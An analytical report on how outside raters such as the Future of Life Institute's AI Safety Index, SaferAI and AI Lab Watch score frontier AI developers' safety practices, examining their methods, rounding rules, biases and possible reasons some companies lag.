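# What external safety ratings of AI developers reveal about lagging practice

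## The ratings and the four explanations to be tested

AI safety ratings are scores that outside groups give AI companies for how well they guard against harm from their models. Most of the rated companies are frontier developers, which build general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. A company may score low because it is short of money, because its leaders don't believe in the dangers, because they object on principle to what the raters want, or because it is badly run. A regulator or customer would respond differently to each cause, so it matters which one applies.

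### The ratings and the companies they cover

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on everything from testing to whistleblowing. The fourth edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2026) came out in July. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. AI Lab Watch is a website where one researcher, Stein-Perlman (2025), scores companies on what they do to avert catastrophe.

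None of the raters is neutral about whether the risks are real. Stein-Perlman writes that he is worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The ratings also share material, since the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and some of its tracking of safety research from AI Lab Watch, though its own panel does the grading. Three low scores for the same company are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

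The July index covers nine developers. The Future of Life Institute chose them based on their standing on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in new models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no top-ten model at the time.

| Developer | Based in | Open-weight models |
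|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | None |
| OpenAI | United States | A few smaller models |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (US parent) | The smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | United States | The Llama family |
| xAI | United States | Older Grok models |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | The GLM family |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Much of the Qwen family |
| DeepSeek | China | Its main models |
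| Mistral | France | Many of its models |

xAI has since become SpaceXAI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, but the index still lists it under the old name.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards or roll the model back. The UK government made this point in 2023 guidance that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quote in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*. The government also acknowledged that open release of low-risk models lets more outsiders test them. Whether a rater should mark down an open-weight developer for being unable to take some safety measures therefore depends partly on one's view of open release.

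The other two ratings cover different sets of companies. SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one. It adds Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Magic from the United States, Cohere from Canada, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Naver from South Korea, and omits Mistral and all three Chinese developers. AI Lab Watch scores seven companies, including Microsoft and DeepSeek. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in all three ratings, a small group to draw conclusions from.

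### What the raters look for

Four terms come up often, and the risk of biological weapons can illustrate all of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, collected the relevant passages from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to release a model that has reached "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

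That level of capability or risk, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, is called a threshold. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI sets its High threshold at the point where a model gives a novice (anyone with basic technical training in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues treat a threshold as one half of an if-then rule. If the model can do a certain dangerous thing, then a certain safeguard must already work to a certain standard. A company that specifies the capability but leaves the safeguard vague has not committed itself to much. Some companies do not specify even the capability, as METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

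A developer checks whether a model has crossed a threshold by running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic, for example, tested how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate acquiring a pathogen. It also ran human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. These trials take much more effort than asking the model a list of questions, because someone has to recruit and supervise the participants.

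A model card, or system card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI reported in the card for its deep research tool that the version without safeguards was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Raters can read the framework and the card, but they did not see the evaluation or attend the meeting where somebody decided what to do about the result. They therefore rely mostly on disclosure, meaning what a company makes public about its safety work, and can easily mistake it for the work itself.

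### Outside yardsticks and two senses of lagging

Besides the raters' own criteria, there are three outside standards. The first is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which sixteen AI companies, and four more since, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which set the next AI summit, in France, as the deadline. The companies also promised to name thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

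The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the three Chinese developers is on the list. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

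California's SB 53 is binding law. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework and report certain safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also follow the framework they publish. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but say that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

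All three yardsticks are mainly about having a plan and following it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no Californian law sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds. The EU Code is stricter here, calling for measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Even so, a company could satisfy much of this with thresholds set far too high to catch anything.

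A company can lag behind its peers or behind an absolute standard. A 2023 forerunner of the current ratings shows both kinds of lag. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored six companies against 42 practices that the UK government had just recommended. The best reached 82%, so every company was below the standard. Meta and Amazon, at 48% and 58%, were also well behind the other four. No company met certain practices, such as inviting outsiders to inspect the data that goes into a model.

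SaferAI's figures allow a rough split between the two. Its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a score of 100% would mean exemplary practice by those criteria. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any rated company has on each criterion would score 51%, which is the peer ceiling. So about 33 points separate the median company from what its peers have shown to be feasible, and the remaining 49 points represent practice that no rated company has reached.

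*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists do not yet agree on what to do, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but companies have not done it. If every developer falls short on some item, the state of the science may well be to blame. That excuse is much weaker for a developer that omits something three of its rivals already do. In this report, a laggard is therefore a developer that scores well below its peers in several ratings and over several editions. Developers that score higher are not necessarily safe. The panel for the July index graded against absolute standards and gave no company more than a C+.

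### The four explanations

Cost is the simplest explanation. Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, and a company with less of these will do less of it. If cost is the cause, the firms that lag should be the poorer ones, and they should skip expensive measures such as human uplift trials or an independent audit. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs almost nothing, so cost would not explain why a rich company lacks one.

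Disbelief means that a company's leaders do not think catastrophic harm from AI is likely enough to plan for. Such a company would still care about ordinary product safety, because customers, courts and newspapers do, but its record should lack measures against catastrophe. Cohere's framework roughly fits this description. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but explicitly leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating models on the ground that the research on them is immature. A company whose models are well short of the frontier might also be right that such risks are not yet its problem, so this kind of omission is at best weak evidence of disbelief.

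Ideology differs from disbelief because a company can take the risks seriously and still refuse a particular measure that conflicts with its beliefs, for instance that AI models should be open to all or that governments should not intervene. If ideology explains the lag, a company will refuse those measures but do the rest of its safety work reasonably well. In the 2023 review, Meta lost most of its points on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which the reviewers connected to its stand on open models, but it did well on research into risks.

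Weak organization means that nobody clearly owns the safety work, that the people who did have left, or that products launch before the work is finished. Under this explanation, the leaders' beliefs hardly matter. The signs would be uneven work, missed deadlines and broken promises, with no clear pattern in what gets done. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. One broken promise is only weak evidence of poor organization, since a company that never meant to keep the promise would have broken it too.

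| Explanation | Who should lag | What should be missing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Poorer firms | Expensive measures | A rich firm that lacks cheap measures |
| Disbelief | Firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk | Measures against catastrophe, with ordinary product safety done | Ordinary product safety is poor as well |
| Ideology | Firms with a declared creed | The particular measures that conflict with the creed | Large gaps that the creed does not touch |
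| Weak organization | Firms with unclear responsibility or high turnover | No clear pattern: uneven work, missed deadlines, broken promises | Punctual, consistent work with a few deliberate omissions |

The explanations' predictions overlap, so some evidence barely helps to distinguish between them. A human uplift trial is expensive and aimed at catastrophe, so cost and disbelief explain its absence equally well. Cheap measures against catastrophe are more useful for separating the two. Writing down a threshold for biological risk takes a few people some weeks, which a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford. The explanations can also be true together. Leaders who doubt the risks are unlikely to hire enough people to manage them, and after a year or two the understaffing will look like disorganization.

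Competition is the first of two further causes that lie mostly outside the company. A developer in a race may cut safety work to save time even if it has plenty of money and believes the risks are real. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall for everyone at once. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases adding conditions that depend on what competitors do. Competition seems to explain why the whole industry is below standard better than why one company is behind the rest, unless the companies that trail in capability feel more pressure.

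The other is law. Chinese developers work under binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that these give them a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. Chinese developers may also have less reason to publish the voluntary policies that the ratings mostly reward. In the United States, New York and Illinois have joined California in passing frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If law drives the differences, lag should vary by country and shrink as legal deadlines arrive. There is some sign that deadlines reduce lag, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, although some of them would probably have done so anyway.

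## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

Each grade in the AI Safety Index is an average of several experts' opinions. The Future of Life Institute chooses the companies and the indicators (the items on which it collects evidence) and compiles a file on each company. Outside reviewers read the files and award letter grades in six subject areas, or domains. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades to produce an overall grade. The grades therefore depend a good deal on choices the institute makes before the reviewers start reading.

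### The companies and the indicators

The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly by how capable their released models are, so a company that has released nothing gets no grade, however it behaves. For this reason, the institute left out Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI at or above human level, in July 2025. The institute allowed DeepSeek an extra edition, as it had done for Meta in December 2025.

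The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators, and the domains differ a lot in size.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of standard safety tests, safeguards against harmful retraining, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
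| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, leaders' statements on extreme risk, positions on regulation |

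Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each safety framework indicator would count for about 4% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator for under 2%. The domains on risk assessment and current harms cover the tests a company has run, how its models behave and what damage they have done. The 22 indicators in the other four domains mostly cover documents, company structure, research and public positions, so a company could probably raise its score noticeably by writing and publishing more.

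In 2025 the institute listed five criteria for choosing indicators, including that enough public evidence exists and that the indicator shows real differences between companies. The index will therefore rarely include an indicator for a practice that every company keeps secret.

The list has also changed with every edition:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Changes to the indicators |
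|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | (starting point for this comparison) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Two one-off security tests out; one set of safety tests and three voluntary commitments in; lobbying moved from governance to information sharing |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Serious incidents and military use added to current harms |

Most indicators carry over between editions, so comparing overall scores is reasonable, but comparing grades in a single domain is riskier. Lobbying was one of five governance indicators in July 2025 and has been one of ten information-sharing indicators since December. A company that fights safety laws is therefore probably marked down less for it than before, and in a different domain. The two indicators added in 2026 cover serious matters (deaths, lawsuits, defence contracts), so a lower grade for current harms may reflect the new questions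 more than any change in conduct.

### How the institute gathers the evidence

Institute staff collected material up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own model cards, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews. They added test results from outside groups and used investigative journalism for what the companies had not disclosed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that later events did not count. The grades concern Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other models of that spring.

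The staff arrange all this in grading sheets. For each indicator, a sheet contains a definition, the reason it matters, the relevant provisions of the EU Code and American state laws, and a column of evidence for each company. On biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's column describes its decision about Claude Opus 4.7, the reasons for it, five kinds of test and how the company ran them. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain the words "Not Mentioned". Reviewers can hardly give a good grade for that, even if a company has done relevant work in private.

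The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute added these summaries in the edition after July 2025, when it conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" because it rewards self-governance and openness, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The summaries give reviewers context but no guidance on how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. The institute says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises (common in America) or to follow draft government standards (common in China), and it leaves reviewers to decide.

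The institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine answered. Only three of the 37 indicators concern whistleblowing, but 16 survey questions do, presumably because companies publish so little about it. The other questions cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and emergency plans. A new question in 2026 asks whether outside testers have financial or other ties to the company. Google DeepMind answered that it pays its testers but that the payment does not depend on what they conclude.

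Most questions are multiple choice, and the options often run from weak practice to strong. For whistleblowing investigations, for example, the weakest option is no deadlines, and the strongest is a reply within seven days, an outcome within 90 days, and a right to go to regulators if the company misses a deadline. Any company can see which answer looks best, and the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

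In the survey, Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures listed, including a full live drill in the past year and a 24-hour duty roster. The Future of Life Institute then listed "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths, probably because of those answers. Z.ai may well have all of this, but nobody outside the company has checked. Candour can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outsiders finished testing its model only after broad use inside the company had begun, and the institute now recommends that it assess the risks of internal use earlier.

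### How the reviewers grade

Seven reviewers received the sheets and survey answers on 3 June. Five are AI researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute says that all seven volunteered and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

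Reviewers grade only the domains they know well. In December the institute required at least three grades before it would calculate a domain score. The July edition does not include that rule or the number of reviewers for each domain, so some of its averages may be based on three or four grades.

The grading scale in the sheets sets absolute standards that are the same for every company, regardless of size or country, so all nine could get an A.

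Within a domain, reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. There is a good case for this, because equal weights would give as much credit for signing a voluntary code as for publishing positions on regulation, and companies would soon learn to collect the easiest points. The panel was sceptical of easy credit, and one reviewer dismissed the commitments that some companies without a framework had signed as too generic to count for much.

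The disadvantage is that two companies may lose marks for different things. For example, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case, although the institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence contracts. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, so the effect was perhaps small, but readers cannot check.

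The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field. But a domain average of 1.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a D, or that half gave a C and half an F. The written comments suggest that such splits happen. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others counted it in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. If the institute published the range of grades for each domain, without names, readers could see where reviewers disagreed.

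### From letters to a score

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American university scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Using the published domain letters for the second step gives the wrong overall score, as xAI's grades show.

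| Domain | xAI's letter | Grade points | Averages the letter can stand for, if rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | 0.7 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Current harms | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Safety frameworks | D | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.29 |
| Existential safety | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Governance and accountability | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Information sharing | D | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.29 |
| Average of the six | | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.94 |

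The grade points add up to 2.7, an average of 0.45, but the institute published 0.65. It appears to calculate with the reviewers' exact averages and round down only when it converts them to letter grades, so an average of 1.25 becomes a D and 0.65 becomes an F. The published score is well within the range this rule allows.

The July edition gives no numerical domain scores, but the December edition does, and those scores support this reading. In December, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment with a score of 2.68, which was 0.02 short of a B-. It gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks with a score of 0.88, which was closer to a D. All 48 domain grades in that edition are consistent with rounding down, and the overall scores match unweighted averages of the domain scores.

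F is the least precise grade, because it covers scores from 0 to 0.69, while the letters just above it each cover 0.3 or 0.4 of a point. In December xAI scored 0.40 on existential safety and DeepSeek scored 0.00, and both got an F. A third of the domain grades in July 2026 are Fs. Averaging the letters can also rank companies in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud's six letters average slightly higher than Z.ai's, but Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher.

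The widely reported findings that no company beat a C+ and that three failed depend partly on how the institute rounds scores. If it rounded to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine overall grades in July would be higher. Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, leaving Mistral with the only F. The scores are low under any rounding rule.

OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in December to a C in July, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the grade boundary at 2.3. Three of its domain grades fell and two rose. One reviewer out of five marking a single domain one full letter lower would reduce the overall score by about the same amount.

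By then, Trager had joined the panel and two of December's eight reviewers had left. If five people grade each domain, replacing one of them with someone a full letter stricter would lower every company's score by 0.2. This would have little effect on how companies rank within an edition, because a strict reviewer is presumably strict with everyone, but it could make a company seem to have got worse since the last edition. Small changes in score between editions are therefore weak evidence that a company has improved or got worse, and changes in letter grade are even weaker evidence.

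The report also contains several small errors. According to its text, no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, but the highest grade in its tables is a D+. OpenAI has a C+ in the results text but a C in the table. One paragraph refers to eight companies but lists nine, and the four parts of the 35-question survey add up to 34 questions. In the published survey answers, OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's reply about changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the grading sheet on biological risk has a different answer for OpenAI. Where the text and tables disagree, the tables are safer to rely on, because OpenAI's C matches its score and the D+ appears in every table that covers existential safety. None of these errors changes an overall score, but they suggest that the institute prepared the report in a hurry.

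### What the method cannot see

The institute acknowledges several gaps in its assessment. For example, it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on security. It looks instead at how companies test their models' ability to help with cyberattacks, but a company could do those tests well and still protect its weights poorly.

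Safety culture is another gap in the evidence, because documents rarely show whether engineers feel able to delay a launch or whether managers listen to them. The whistleblowing indicators capture some of this, but mainly through written policies and conflicts that became public. Companies' internal use of new models is also hard to see, so the indicator on dangerous-capability evaluations concentrates on public releases.

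The institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice when developers do not disclose what they do. This probably matters most for the lowest-ranked developers, since reviewers had the least to read about them.

The current harms domain comes closest to measuring results, but standard tests miss much of what people worry about, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or the effects of AI on education. The institute therefore advises readers to treat the test results as a minimum. eWeek cautions business customers that a good grade for governance or disclosure does not show how a model will behave or resist attack in a particular product.

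### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns on AI safety. When the July edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The institute says it publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

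Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute directly. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could have sound reasons to decline either. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, getting an A on both rather than an F would raise a company's overall score by 0.13 points. That could change its letter grade but is far too little to move a lagging company into the lead.

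To limit bias, the institute leaves all grading to the panel, applies the same search rules to every company and publishes its evidence and the survey answers in full. These safeguards help because a company that thinks its column is wrong can point to the error, but they don't make the exercise neutral. The institute still selects the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and some of the reviewers are campaigners too. Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and on the Future of Life Institute's website he calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is remote would reasonably discount the existential safety domain. If the institute's views affect the grades, they probably lower everyone's more than they favour one company over another.

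One exception matters for explaining why companies lag. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another tracks the company's stance on safety regulation. A company therefore loses marks if its leaders dismiss the risks or oppose regulation on principle, even if its safety work is good. Its low overall score would then be poor evidence that disbelief or ideology leads to weak practice, because those views themselves lowered the score. The grades for risk assessment and current harms are better for testing those explanations, since neither domain has an indicator for what a company's leaders say about catastrophe or regulation.

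## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch score companies

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch don't use an outside panel. The people who chose the criteria also gave the scores, and they published their reasons, so a reader who doubts a score can look up why the company got it. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. SaferAI now scores only the text of safety frameworks, while for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman counted any public information about what a company was doing.

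### SaferAI's benchmark and scale

SaferAI explains in *Towards quantitative AI risk management* that it built its rating system from its own general scheme for managing AI risk, which is based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The version that Stelling and colleagues used has 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions.

The dimensions roughly follow the order in which a risk manager would work. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk to accept and which measurable signs would show that a model is nearing that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. For biological weapons, a complete framework would describe how someone might use a model to build one and state the highest chance of this that the company will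 accept. It would also specify which test result triggers stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who can stop a release.

This is a demanding standard. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents over decades, and some of the methods an AI company would need may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field and call their benchmark aspirational. They use it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. Comparisons between companies are therefore probably more informative than each company's distance from 100%, and a score of 34% is not a failing grade.

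On each criterion, a company can get one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Exemplary practice |

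One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The twelve companies received 780 scores in total, and SaferAI published a reason, any relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement for each score. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Since the same person scored governance for every company, a generous scorer would distort comparisons between companies less than comparisons between dimensions.

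The weights are also SaferAI's own judgement, and they vary a lot. Covering the main risks known from the literature counts for 5% of the overall score, and justifying any omissions counts for another 5%. A promise to let outside testers write their reports independently, which no company makes, counts for just under 0.2%.

### Why "may" scores lower than "will"

SaferAI gives lower marks for wording that leaves a company free to do nothing. For example, "we may consider" pausing development earns less than "we will pause". SaferAI argues that a framework should settle what a company will do before a danger appears, so that outsiders can judge the plan in advance and later check whether the company followed it.

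xAI's framework shows how much a few words can matter. In February 2025 the company undertook to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases and to let outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it no longer committed to outside tests of its safeguards. SaferAI lowered its scores on several criteria, including escalation after incidents and outside verification. Google DeepMind lost marks in a similar way when it changed a statement that it would update its safety arguments into one that it may do so if necessary.

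There is a reasonable case for cautious wording. Nobody knows yet which safeguards will work on much more capable models, and a company that commits too rigidly could end up following a bad plan, or distorting its risk assessments to avoid triggering one. The law may also encourage cautious wording. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". The company would then lose marks with SaferAI even if its engineers carried on as before. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. I think that is right, but a drop in score after a rewrite is still only weak evidence that a company's practice got worse.

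### From framework text to a score

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, is a useful criterion for comparison because three companies handled it very differently. SaferAI's ideal is a number that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. One of its examples is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

Meta lists six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is widespread economic damage through large-scale scams. SaferAI gave this 75%, the highest score of any company, and noted that Meta could have specified how much damage and to how many people.

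xAI is more precise. It concentrates on requests that carry a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It got only 50%, because it also names loss of control over AI as a risk but sets no limit for it.

Google DeepMind sets capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", but does not define the term. It declines to set criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. SaferAI gave the company 10%.

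These scores are for the first of five criteria on risk tolerance. The other four are harder to meet:

| Criterion | Weight | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a limit for every risk it covers | 27% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Attaches probabilities to the limit | 27% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Expresses the limit entirely in numbers | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about the limit | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
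| Justifies accepting more risk than other industries | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score for risk tolerance** | | **22%** | **13%** | **4%** |

Meta's 10% for probabilities is generous, because it rests on a sentence in which the company says it hopes to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Google DeepMind got 10% for consultation because it draws on research and on information shared through industry forums when it reviews its thresholds.

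A company that described its limits perfectly in words but gave no probabilities would still get only 27% from the first criterion. A nuclear operator can estimate the chance of a pump failing because many pumps have failed, but no one has comparable data on AI-assisted bioterrorism, so any figure would be partly a guess. SaferAI argues, in its comments on Google DeepMind, that a company works with some tolerance whether or not it writes it down, so it should publish the one it currently uses. This seems a good argument for asking for a rough figure, but not a precise one.

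xAI's lower mark also shows an odd feature of the criterion. Meta's framework does not mention loss of control at all, so Meta did not need a limit for it here. xAI did name the risk and lost marks for leaving the job half done. Meta pays for its omission elsewhere, since it gets 25% for covering the known risks while xAI gets 50%, and that criterion carries about twice the weight. A reader who looked at risk tolerance alone would get the wrong impression.

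### From criteria to an overall score

SaferAI uses its weights to combine the 65 scores into one score per dimension, then takes a plain average of the four dimensions. The table gives the results for Anthropic and xAI, the median for all twelve companies, and the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | Criteria | Anthropic | xAI | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | 26% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
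| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | 21% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21 | 41% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20 | 49% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **65** | **34%** | **16%** | **18%** | **51%** |

Anthropic's four scores average 34%, and xAI's average 16%. The two companies score about the same on describing risks and setting limits. Nearly all of the 18-point difference comes from safeguards and governance, which can't be seen from the overall scores.

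Small differences in the overall score mean very little. The criterion of describing a limit for every risk makes up about 2.3% of the total, so the gap between Meta's 75% and Google DeepMind's 10% on it accounts for 1.5 points overall. Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one point (21% to 20%). If SaferAI had graded the phrase "severe harm" more leniently, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta.

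Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the text, for example, Meta leads on risk analysis and evaluation with 30%, but in the main results table OpenAI leads with 28% and Meta has 27%. In the appendix, Anthropic's overall score is 35%, but its four dimension scores average 34%. The main table is the best source because every company's overall score there, for all twelve companies, matches the average of its dimension scores. Most discrepancies are a few points or less.

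### How SaferAI builds the peer ceiling

To calculate the peer ceiling, SaferAI takes the highest score any company got on each criterion and combines these scores with the usual weights. For risk tolerance, a company that copied the best text on every point would have the limits Meta describes and Meta's hope of quantification, plus Google DeepMind's 10% score for consultation. It would score 23%, barely above Meta's own 22%. Companies could copy far more from each other in governance, where OpenAI and Naver both have a board committee with authority over AI risk, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

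The ceiling is 55 points above the median for governance but only 11 points above it for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt good governance practices from other industries but mostly haven't, whereas methods for risk analysis may still need to be invented. So a company that scores far below the ceiling, especially on governance, can't easily blame the state of the science.

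A company that scores below its rivals could still claim that nobody has shown their provisions work. The highest scores are for promises, and it is unclear whether a provision that suits one company would suit another. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The paper points out that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier for them to publish ambitious documents. Naver scores 10% overall but shares the top score for board oversight.

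SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this. It is an obvious conflict of interest, because people who know the criteria can help a company write text that meets them, and SaferAI then graded the result. The conflict also affects the ceiling, because G42 has the best provisions on a management risk committee and on external audits. Under the paper's weights, leaving G42 out would lower the ceiling by roughly one and a half points, so the conflict casts doubt on G42's position but hardly on anything else.

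### What changed after the first ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, with grades out of 5. Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that xAI did worst. At that time SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers. By July 2025 it had switched to scoring only companies' frameworks, on a scale from 0 to 100%, the method that Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes.

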